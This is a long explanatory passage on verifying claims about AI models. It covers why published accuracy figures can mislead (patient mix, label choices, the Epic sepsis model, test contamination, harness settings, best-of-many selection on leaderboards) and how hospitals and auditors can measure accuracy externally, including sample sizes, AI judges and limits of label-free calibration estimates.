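Openness also does not guarantee that anyone will look. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, adapted from remarks that the researcher danah boyd prepared for a 2016 discussion in the European Parliament, gives the example of Heartbleed. Heartbleed was a security flaw in OpenSSL, software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The source code was public, many skilled programmers worked with it, and businesses had strong reasons to want it secure. The flaw still went unnoticed from 2011 to 2014. Outsiders could have checked the software's security throughout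 that time, but nobody checked it well enough.

### Checking one output and checking a system

Some outputs are easy to check even when the system that produced them is opaque. It takes a while to find the factors of 8,051 by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The RSA challenge numbers are much larger products of two secret primes. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits (829 bits). An ordinary laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second and compare the result with the challenge number, and this check would work just as well if an unreliable model had guessed the factors.

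Another example is the "seed" numbers behind widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. By one account, the agency had made the seeds by running phrases through a hash function, a standard procedure for scrambling data. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for those phrases. Anyone can check a proposed phrase by running it through the same function and comparing the result with the published seed. The seeds are so long that a chance match is practically impossible, so a match would be convincing no matter who or what suggested the phrase.

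A mathematical proof written in a formal language offers the same kind of assurance. A checking program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, but they don't have to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. Kroll and colleagues describe how programmers can attach such proofs to software to guarantee that it has a stated property on every possible input. Nobody could prove a diagnostic model's accuracy from its program alone, because accuracy also depends on which patients have the disease.

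For the same reason, a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether it is correct. To check a result of "diseased", the hospital needs a biopsy, another doctor's reading or months of follow-up, which may be the work it bought the model to avoid. With a forecast, the reader has to wait for the event, and even then one event rarely shows whether the forecast was accurate, since a 70% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day.

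This difference affects how much accuracy matters. Someone who uses a model to factor numbers can multiply each proposed pair and discard the wrong ones, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may still be useful. The hospital does not know which diagnoses are wrong, so it has to rely on the model's overall accuracy.

A single verified output is weak evidence of overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that its model is 90% accurate or 60% accurate. If the model correctly diagnoses one randomly chosen patient, the hospital's confidence in the higher figure rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Ten correct diagnoses out of ten would raise it to 98%. But if the developer picks which diagnoses to show, it can find ten correct ones at either accuracy, so the hospital's confidence should stay at 50%. Likewise, correctly factoring one RSA number shows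 that a model succeeded once, but not how often it fails.

### What disclosure contributes

Disclosure can still make verification much easier. Brundage and colleagues complain that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess. Almost no test result could refute a brochure's claim of "expert-level accuracy". But if a model card reports 90% accuracy on adult chest scans, measured against radiologists' labels at a threshold of 0.5, the hospital knows which test would refute it.

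Details also help testers choose what to test. Someone who can see a program's internals can work out which inputs are likely to change its output, as Kroll and colleagues explain, and choose test cases accordingly. A short document can help too. According to the card for the smiling detector, its test data contain no information on skin type, so photographs of people with different skin types would be a good place to start.

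Customers and regulators can also cite a specific published figure in court if it proves false, which can discourage companies from publishing. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies say less about their models' risks than about their capabilities partly because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits, whereas high capability scores help sell the product.

The dispute over nH Predict shows how informative a few simple figures can be. The US health insurer UnitedHealth used this tool to predict how long elderly patients would need nursing or rehabilitation after an illness. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes the case. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it adopted the tool. A lawsuit alleges that roughly nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but that fewer than one in 500 patients appealed.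 The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to hand over internal policies, training materials and other records.

Cofone points out that the company could have released both alleged figures without revealing any code. He also thinks that together they reveal a system making errors at scale, but the figures can't establish that. Suppose patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180. The appeals identify 180 wrong denials and 20 right ones but leave the other 99,800 undecided, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% success rate would overestimate the share of all denials that are wrong. Still, if the allegations are true, they are a strong reason for independent doctors to review a random sample of the unappealed denials.

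Cofone recommends different disclosures for different audiences, such as summary figures for the public, detailed validation studies for regulators, and code for independent auditors who agree to keep it confidential. An auditor could then verify claims that the public could not.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure disclosure by AI companies. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers and customers adapt to many tasks. The December 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Changes in method may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and some were stricter.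 But fewer companies also agreed to prepare reports for the index, and seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse.

The index gives companies points for publishing information but does not test whether that information is true. Two researchers independently judge whether a company's disclosure on each indicator is specific enough to earn the point, then settle any disagreement. A company can sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. The researchers do not repeat the company's measurements, so a company that invented a plausible figure for its energy use could outscore one that published nothing.

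For a few indicators, publication and truth coincide. If an index researcher can download a model's weights, the company has released them. Other indicators ask whether a company has published the code and prompts (the text given to the model) that outsiders need to repeat an evaluation. Comparing these with the indicators for published results shows how often disclosure stops short of verifiability:

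| Type of evaluation | Companies that published results, out of 13 | Companies that published the code and prompts to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 | 2 |
| What risks it poses | 4 | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs and IBM made their capability results repeatable, and both also release their models' weights. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so a reader who repeats a test and gets the same score still cannot tell how much of that score comes from questions the model had already seen.

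## What a true accuracy figure can leave out

Suppose the hospital's developer is honest and careful. It tested the model on 1,000 labelled scans, the model classified 900 correctly, and the card reports 90% accuracy. That figure is true, but it can still mislead the hospital because it depends on whose scans the developer used, how it labelled them, how it ran the model and how many attempts it made, and the card may leave out any of these.

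### Patients unlike the hospital's own

Suppose the developer collected its scans at a cancer centre, where half the patients had tumours and most of the tumours were large. The hospital wants to screen 10,000 people, of whom 5% have tumours, mostly small. The table assumes that the model does as well on each type of patient at the hospital as it did at the cancer centre.

| | Developer's test set | Hospital's patients |
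|---|---|---|
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 460 of 500 | 8,740 of 9,500 |
| Large tumours found | 380 of 400 | 95 of 100 |
| Small tumours found | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 67% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 92% | 31% |

The model is slightly more accurate at the hospital than its card states, yet it misses a third of the tumours, and more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are correct, the positive predictive value in the last row, falls steeply when a disease is rare. Accuracy stays high despite these errors because most of the hospital's patients are healthy, and even a program that called everybody healthy would be 95% accurate.

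If the card had listed results by tumour size, the hospital could have done this calculation before buying. But the calculation will be wrong if the model does worse on the same type of patient at the hospital, perhaps because the hospital's scanner produces darker images. If the developer has never seen images from that scanner, it has nothing to disclose, and the hospital has to test the model on its own scans.

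### Convenient labels

Now suppose the developer started with 1,200 scans, asked three radiologists to label each one, and kept only the 1,000 on which all three agreed. It reasonably dropped the other 200 because it didn't know the right answers. But scans that divide radiologists are probably harder for the model too. If biopsies later showed that the model was right on only 120 of the discarded scans, its accuracy would be 90% on the scans the developer kept but 85% (1,020 / 1,200) on the full set.

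A developer can show what its accuracy figure leaves out by publishing its rule for excluding cases and the number it excluded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. After checking that people could solve the questions, the researchers, who work at Google, still dropped 115 of 251 families of four closely related questions because of problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

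The paper also discloses how refusals were scored and gives the result under the alternative rule. Its strictest measure credits a model for a family of four questions only if the model answers every question correctly all four times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on this measure with refusals counted as failures, and would have scored 67.4% with refusals counted as correct.

Even a fully disclosed rule can produce wrong labels. To find out whether it has, someone has to relabel a sample of the cases, preferably with better evidence such as biopsies. They can reuse the old scans if the developer is willing to share them.

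### The Epic sepsis model

Differences in patients and labels both affected Epic's sepsis model, one of the most widely used prediction models in US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sells patient-record software, and it built the model into that software to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. The company developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. It reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

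In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the university's medical centre. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
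| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes this as poor discrimination and also notes poor calibration, meaning the predicted risks did not match how often sepsis occurred. The counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, while a program that never raised an alert would have reached 93%.

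Part of the gap probably came from the labels. Epic had built the model to predict sepsis as hospitals recorded it for billing, so a patient whose sepsis doctors overlooked could count as healthy. Wong's team instead identified sepsis by applying clinical criteria to the patients' records.

Timing also affected the result. The Michigan researchers used only the scores that the model produced before sepsis began. When they added scores from the three hours after it began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and a model that responds to those orders can achieve a high AUC without giving doctors new information. Michigan's patients also differed from those at Epic's three health systems. The study does not fully separate the effects of timing and patient differences, but the rise to 0.80 suggests that timing alone could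 explain much of the gap.

Other hospitals obtained different results with the same version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The results are hard to compare partly because the model updates its score throughout a stay. One evaluator may judge each patient by the highest score, while another judges every score separately, and both can report a correct AUC.

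Epic released a second version in November 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the changes. The first version was a regression model with the same fixed weights everywhere. The second combines many decision trees, and it is now trained on local data, with an international consensus definition of sepsis as its label.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and reports improved results, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were still unhelpful, which burdened staff. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model locally. If Epic had published its sepsis definition and the time window for its original AUC, buyers would have had good reason to doubt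 that the figure applied to early warning, but they would still have needed a test like Michigan's to learn that the AUC was 0.63.

### Averages over unequal groups

A model can also do badly on a group too small to affect the average much. Suppose 900 of the developer's 1,000 scans came from adults and 100 from children, and the model classified 837 of the adult scans and 63 of the children's scans correctly. The card's overall figure of 90% would be true, but the model would be 93% accurate for adults and 63% accurate for children.

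Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 68.9% overall on the strict measure, but 93.3% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and only 47.9% on questions about what is visible in an image. A customer who wanted to process photographs would learn little from the overall score.

Breaking the results down by group exposes a weakness if the test contains enough cases from that group. The standard error for the 100 children is 4.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 72%, which is precise enough to show a problem. With only ten children, the interval would be too wide to show one. The leading model in the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, has an interval from 72% to 100% for reasoning and language because that category has only 18 families of questions.

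The developer also chooses which groups to report results for, and can't report on a characteristic that nobody recorded, such as skin type in the smiling detector's test data. Somebody would have to collect new photographs of enough people of each skin type to measure how accuracy differs between them.

### Test cases that the model has already seen

A test case is contaminated if it, or a close copy, was in the model's training data. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 test scans were also in the training data, and the model had in effect memorised their labels. It gets all 500 right, along with 400 of the other 500. The developer correctly reports 90% accuracy, but accuracy on new patients is 80%.

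An honest developer may not notice that the training and test data overlap. One scan of a patient can end up in the training data and another scan of the same patient in the test data. Language models train on text from much of the web, which may include published test questions and their answers.

Training on similar questions can raise a score even if none of the test questions leak. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They fine-tuned a model several times with the same amount of training, varying only the share of the data that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little,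 so the gain on ArenaHard, though real, was a poor guide to the model's general ability.

Developers can search their training data for copies of the test cases and publish the overlap. Such a search catches exact copies more reliably than paraphrases or altered images, and readers who can't see the training data have to trust the result. Test cases created after training ended provide stronger evidence. Keeping questions secret also helps, which is why Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544. However, anyone who tests a closed model over the internet has to send the questions to its developer, so a secret test can lose some of its protection with use.

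### The test set-up

Testers usually run a large language model through a harness, which is software that passes the task to the model, controls what information the model retains and returns its actions. Two testers using different harnesses can get very different scores for the same model.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

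The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Effort in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

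| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argued that a test without these settings understates the performance customers get, because its products use both. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests all developers' models under the same conditions, and now reports both results.

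The higher figure is probably more useful to a customer who uses the model through OpenAI's own products. Someone whose software discards the model's reasoning after every step may get results closer to the lower one. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure without mentioning a harness.

A medical model is also tested under a particular set-up. The developer may have resized the scans in a certain way or had a technician discard blurred ones. Publishing the settings and test code would expose such choices, but hospital staff would still have to run the model within their own software and routine to find out how accurate it will be there.

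### One try and repeated tries

Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. A tester can give credit for one success in several tries, for success on a single try, or only for success every time. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated all three kinds of score. For Gemini 4 Carbon they came out as follows:

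| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 100% |
| At least one right answer in four tries at one question | 97.0% |
| A right answer on a single try | 95.6% |
| Four right answers in four tries at one question | 93.8% |
| Sixteen right answers in 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 80.5% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, the probability of 16 successes in a row would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The models did better than that because their failures clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

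A small accuracy gap between two models on a single try can become large when a customer needs consistent answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points below it on the strictest measure. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had answered wrongly.

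A developer that ran its test several times can publish every result, so readers can calculate whichever score they need. If it ran the test only once, it has no information about consistency to disclose, and somebody has to repeat the test. If a diagnostic model always gives the same answer for the same image file, a hospital would need to scan some patients twice to see whether a slight change of position alters the diagnosis.

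### The best of many runs

Developers usually train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. This is sensible, but the best score tends to overstate the released version's accuracy, because that version probably came first partly by luck.

Suppose a developer has ten variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 500 cases. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. Some variants will score 68% and others 72% by chance. The expected score of the best of k variants is approximately

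p + m × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Here p is the true accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the variants' chance errors, and m is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and the best of ten equally good variants is expected to score 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or about 73%, with the extra three points due to chance.

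In practice, variants of one model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so their scores rise and fall together and selection has less luck to exploit:

| Variants tested | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 72.2% |
| 27 | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 73.6% |

The usual error bars do not correct for choosing the best-scoring of several variants. For a single variant, a 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the true accuracy about 2.5% of the time. For the best of ten independent, equally accurate variants, this happens 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, of the time. If the variants differ in accuracy, selection tends to pick a better one, but its score still partly reflects luck.

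The launch of GPT-6 Astra may offer a small public example. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft announcement sent to journalists gave the model 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's results for the adapted harness include 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, the best of the six settings. OpenAI therefore appears to have replaced one setting's result with the best one. The company told Fortune only that adjustments between drafts are normal, because it verifies results before publication. The change is tiny, and ARC Prize published all six scores, so readers can judge its importance.

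### Undisclosed variants on Chatbot Arena

Readers can't make that judgement when the losing scores stay private. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies to test many unreleased models at once and publish only the score they preferred. The Arena asks people to vote between models and estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The resulting rating measures preference rather than accuracy, but choosing the best of several noisy ratings inflates the published one in the same way.

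The researchers assembled data on 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find the private variants, they collected about 5,800 more comparisons from the website in early 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

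They also tried the strategy themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the error of about 20 points on each rating, so it came from chance. A company could still have published the higher rating and withdrawn the lower one. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

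The size of the usual benefit is less certain. The paper also simulates this benefit, but reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained about its treatment there. This is a reason to check their criticism of rival companies carefully, but the effect of selection follows from the statistics. The researchers recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. A separate problem is whether the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was the one Meta released.

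### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried, so they can't accurately correct its results for luck. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead start with a model's published lead over a rival and calculate how many hidden variants the company could have tested before luck became a plausible explanation for that lead.

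Yang and Chen start with the lead divided by its standard error. With one variant and no real advantage, a lead of more than 1.64 standard errors occurs 5% of the time. Hidden variants raise the lead required, but by less if their scores are strongly correlated. The resulting curve shows the largest number of variants for which the lead is still large enough, at each assumed minimum correlation. In the scenarios they illustrate, 27 correlated variants require the same lead as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

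They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined one model's lead over the next in 394 pairs, each with models from different providers. Only three leads exceeded 1.64 standard errors, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The other 391 therefore lacked statistical support even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. A model near the top of the ranking may still be clearly better than one near the bottom.

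The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 0.45% of the time with a single variant. A simple correction multiplies this probability by the number of variants, and is valid however the variants are correlated. The corrected probability reaches the 5% limit with 11 variants and about 12% with 27. If the correlations are like those Yang and Chen measured in public models, the lead remains significant with up to 13 to 17 variants. For it to remain significant with 27, the correlation must be at least about 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant with 27 variants under every adjustment in the main analysis.

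The correlation is the weak point, because outsiders can't measure it for models they have never seen. It is hard to estimate even for public models. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen obtained a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions and 0.46 when they matched the calculation to the leaderboard's average. The second figure rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one benchmark, instead of single questions, as the random sample.

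Their verdicts are not evidence that any company did hidden testing. The figure of 27 variants comes from Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena, a different platform, and serves only as a reference point. A lead that fails the test may still reflect a real advantage that the data are too weak to establish. Passing the test supports the claim that at least one of the provider's variants is better than the rival, though not necessarily the one it submitted. The method also requires the company to have fixed its set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps building new ones in response to its scores.

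Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask each provider for the number of candidates it tested and a record showing that it chose the full set before seeing any results. The number alone would let readers discount the winning score, but they would have to trust the provider's count. Retesting the winner on new cases avoids this problem. If the developer with ten equally good variants submits its 73% winner to a test on 500 new cases, the expected score is 70%, however many losing variants it did not report.

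## Measuring accuracy from outside

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy on its own patients without seeing the weights, because the calculation needs only the model's outputs and the correct answers.

### The test procedure

The hospital would go through the following steps:

1. Define the population, such as all adults who will have a chest scan there next year, and draw cases from it at random. Next year's scans don't exist yet, so the hospital samples last year's and assumes that its patients and scanners will stay much the same.
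2. Label every scan independently of the model. The radiologists should not see the model's output, because they might defer to it on difficult scans. Biopsies and follow-up records make better labels where they exist.
3. Keep the labels secret, and keep the scans secret until the test begins, so that the developer cannot prepare for them.
4. Fix the threshold and the treatment of unreadable scans in advance, then run every scan through the software that the doctors will use.
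5. Count the matches.
6. State the accuracy with its confidence interval, the population and the labelling rule.

If the model classifies 870 of 1,000 scans correctly, its measured accuracy is 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 89%. The 90% accuracy stated on the card is outside that interval, so it probably does not hold for this hospital's patients, even if the developer reported its own test correctly.

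The standard error of an accuracy estimate depends only on the accuracy and the number of cases, so the calculation is the same for a three-rule model and a network with billions of weights. The size of the population hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. A thousand randomly chosen patients give about the same precision for a city as for a country.

A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for wrong labels. If the radiologists mislabel 5% of the scans at random, a model that is right on 90% of them will appear to be right on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. Adding more scans would only narrow the interval around 86%. The hospital can correct the figure if it knows how often its radiologists are wrong, which it could learn by comparing some of their labels with biopsies.

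### The case for leaving the box closed

Some philosophers and doctors think this kind of testing makes it unnecessary to examine the algorithm's inner workings. Dancy (2023) argues in *Transparency* that anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions about other people needs to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. Both are statistical questions that testers can answer with data. Anyone who uses an algorithm to predict what a person will do also needs to know which facts influence the prediction, and can find out by changing the inputs one at a time.

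*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out that doctors already prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. The review concludes that doctors can appraise clinical AI by the usual methods of evidence-based medicine, with or without explanations. However, it rejects black boxes that act without a human in the loop, on grounds of fair procedure. *“Just” accuracy?* describes a similar view from the philosopher London, who puts tested accuracy first because opaque decisions are common in medicine. The paper itself argues that patients are owed explanations when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources.

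Measuring accuracy alone does not require access to a model's internals. If the model got 870 of 1,000 scans right, reading its weights would not change the count. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries yield concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. It leaves open which audits need more than query access.

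### Sample sizes

Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives the number of cases n that a test needs for a margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy p near 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number:

| Margin of error | Cases needed near 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 |
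| ±2 points | 865 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 |
| ±0.5 points | 13,830 |

Labelling is usually the main expense. If a radiologist needs five minutes per scan, 865 scans take 72 hours, and three independent readings of each scan take 216 hours.

The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If a model makes no errors in the test, its standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its error rate is known exactly. The tester should instead calculate how likely an error-free test would be if the model were worse than claimed. A model that errs on average once in 1,000 cases has a 0.999ⁿ probability of making no errors in n cases, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. After 3,000 error-free cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that they are rarer than 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 error-free cases.

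A single error in the test raises the requirement from 3,000 cases to about 4,700. A good model that errs once in 10,000 cases still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 and failing the test. The labels also have to be nearly perfect. If 1% of them are wrong, a flawless model will appear to make about 30 errors, and somebody will have to re-examine every disagreement between the model and the labels.

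Measuring accuracy for a small group requires a larger random sample. If children are 5% of the hospital's patients, a random sample has to include 17,300 patients to contain 865 children. The hospital can avoid this by picking children from its records, but it still has to label 865 scans for each group it wants to measure to within 2 points, or 8,650 scans for ten separate groups.

The hospital can't easily pick out patients with tumours, because it doesn't know who has one until the patients are labelled. If 5% of patients have tumours, a random sample of 865 contains only about 43 of them, and an estimate of the model's sensitivity would have a margin of about 14 points if the true figure were 67%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 340 patients with tumours, and so a sample of about 6,800. The same precision for children, at the same tumour rate, would require a random sample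 of 136,000 patients if children make up 5% of all patients. Old biopsy records could supply more tumours more cheaply, though patients who had biopsies may differ from those who did not.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

Since labels cost so much, testers would like to do without them. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 unlabelled scans. The following two worlds would both fit what the hospital sees:

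| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans that show a tumour | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Unflagged scans that show a tumour | 50 of 900 | 100 of 900 |
| Correct classifications | 900 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

The two scenarios differ only in the correct answers. The model, the scans, the outputs and the number of tumours are the same. Without knowing some of the correct answers or making an assumption about them, the hospital can't tell whether the model's accuracy is 90% or 80%.

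A common assumption is that the new patients resemble the old ones in some stated way. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that old labels are enough to determine a model's accuracy on new data only if the assumptions fix how likely each answer is for each new input, so no method works for every kind of change in the data.

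A made-up example shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose the developer tested a model on 500 patients with tumours, of whom it flagged 450, and 500 healthy people, of whom it flagged 150. Its accuracy was 80%. At the hospital, the same model flags 36% of unlabelled scans instead of 60%. There are two natural explanations:

| Assumption | What it implies | Estimated accuracy at the hospital |
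|---|---|---|
| The model still flags 90% of tumours and 30% of healthy people | Only 10% of the hospital's patients have tumours | 72% |
| A flagged scan is still right 75% of the time and an unflagged one 87.5% | The hospital simply has fewer suspicious-looking scans | 83% |

The unlabelled scans are compatible with both, so the hospital needs outside knowledge, such as its usual rate of tumours, to choose between them.

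Methods of this kind can still work well when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. On old labelled data, they set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is their estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data. Across several kinds of change in image and text data, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The proof implies that the method must still fail on some changes. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on estimating performance without new labels still makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

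### AI judges

Another way to save on labels is to have a second AI model, called a judge, mark the answers. This replaces the correct answers with the judge's answers, which may be systematically wrong. A judge that is right 84% of the time would give 100% to a copy of itself and only 84% to a perfect model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge's scores can rank models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy when every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some further questions.

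A tester can correct for this bias with a small labelled sample. Suppose the judge accepts 88% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 400 of them and accept 84%, while the judge accepts 90% of the same 400. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high on the checked answers, so the tester subtracts 6 points from 88% to get a corrected estimate of 82%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers on a small labelled set and building those rates into the test.

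Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The hospital would still need at least 433 of its 865 labels. In their experiments the savings were usually smaller, and exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. For a new model that may be better than every available judge, experts still have to do much of the labelling.

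### The Verification Tax

The two-worlds argument also applies to a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. A calibrated model can be inaccurate, and an accurate one can be badly calibrated, for instance if it is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

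ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

If a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 400 with 60% confidence and gets 65% right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, April 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, presents a theorem about estimating a model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, without labels. Wang compares a perfectly calibrated model with a badly calibrated one that gives the same answers and confidence scores. Any method that uses no labels must return the same estimate for both models, so for one of them it is wrong by at least half the difference between their calibration errors. Under Wang's usual assumptions, the worst-case error of the estimate is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to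 1, however many unlabelled answers the method uses. Having the model check its own answers or asking another model to judge them does not help.

The bound of 0.5 describes an extreme case, such as a model that is always certain and always wrong. A corollary covers ordinary cases, such as a model that is always 95% confident and might be right either 95% or 65% of the time. Any label-free estimate of this model's calibration error will be off by at least 15 points for one of those two accuracies.

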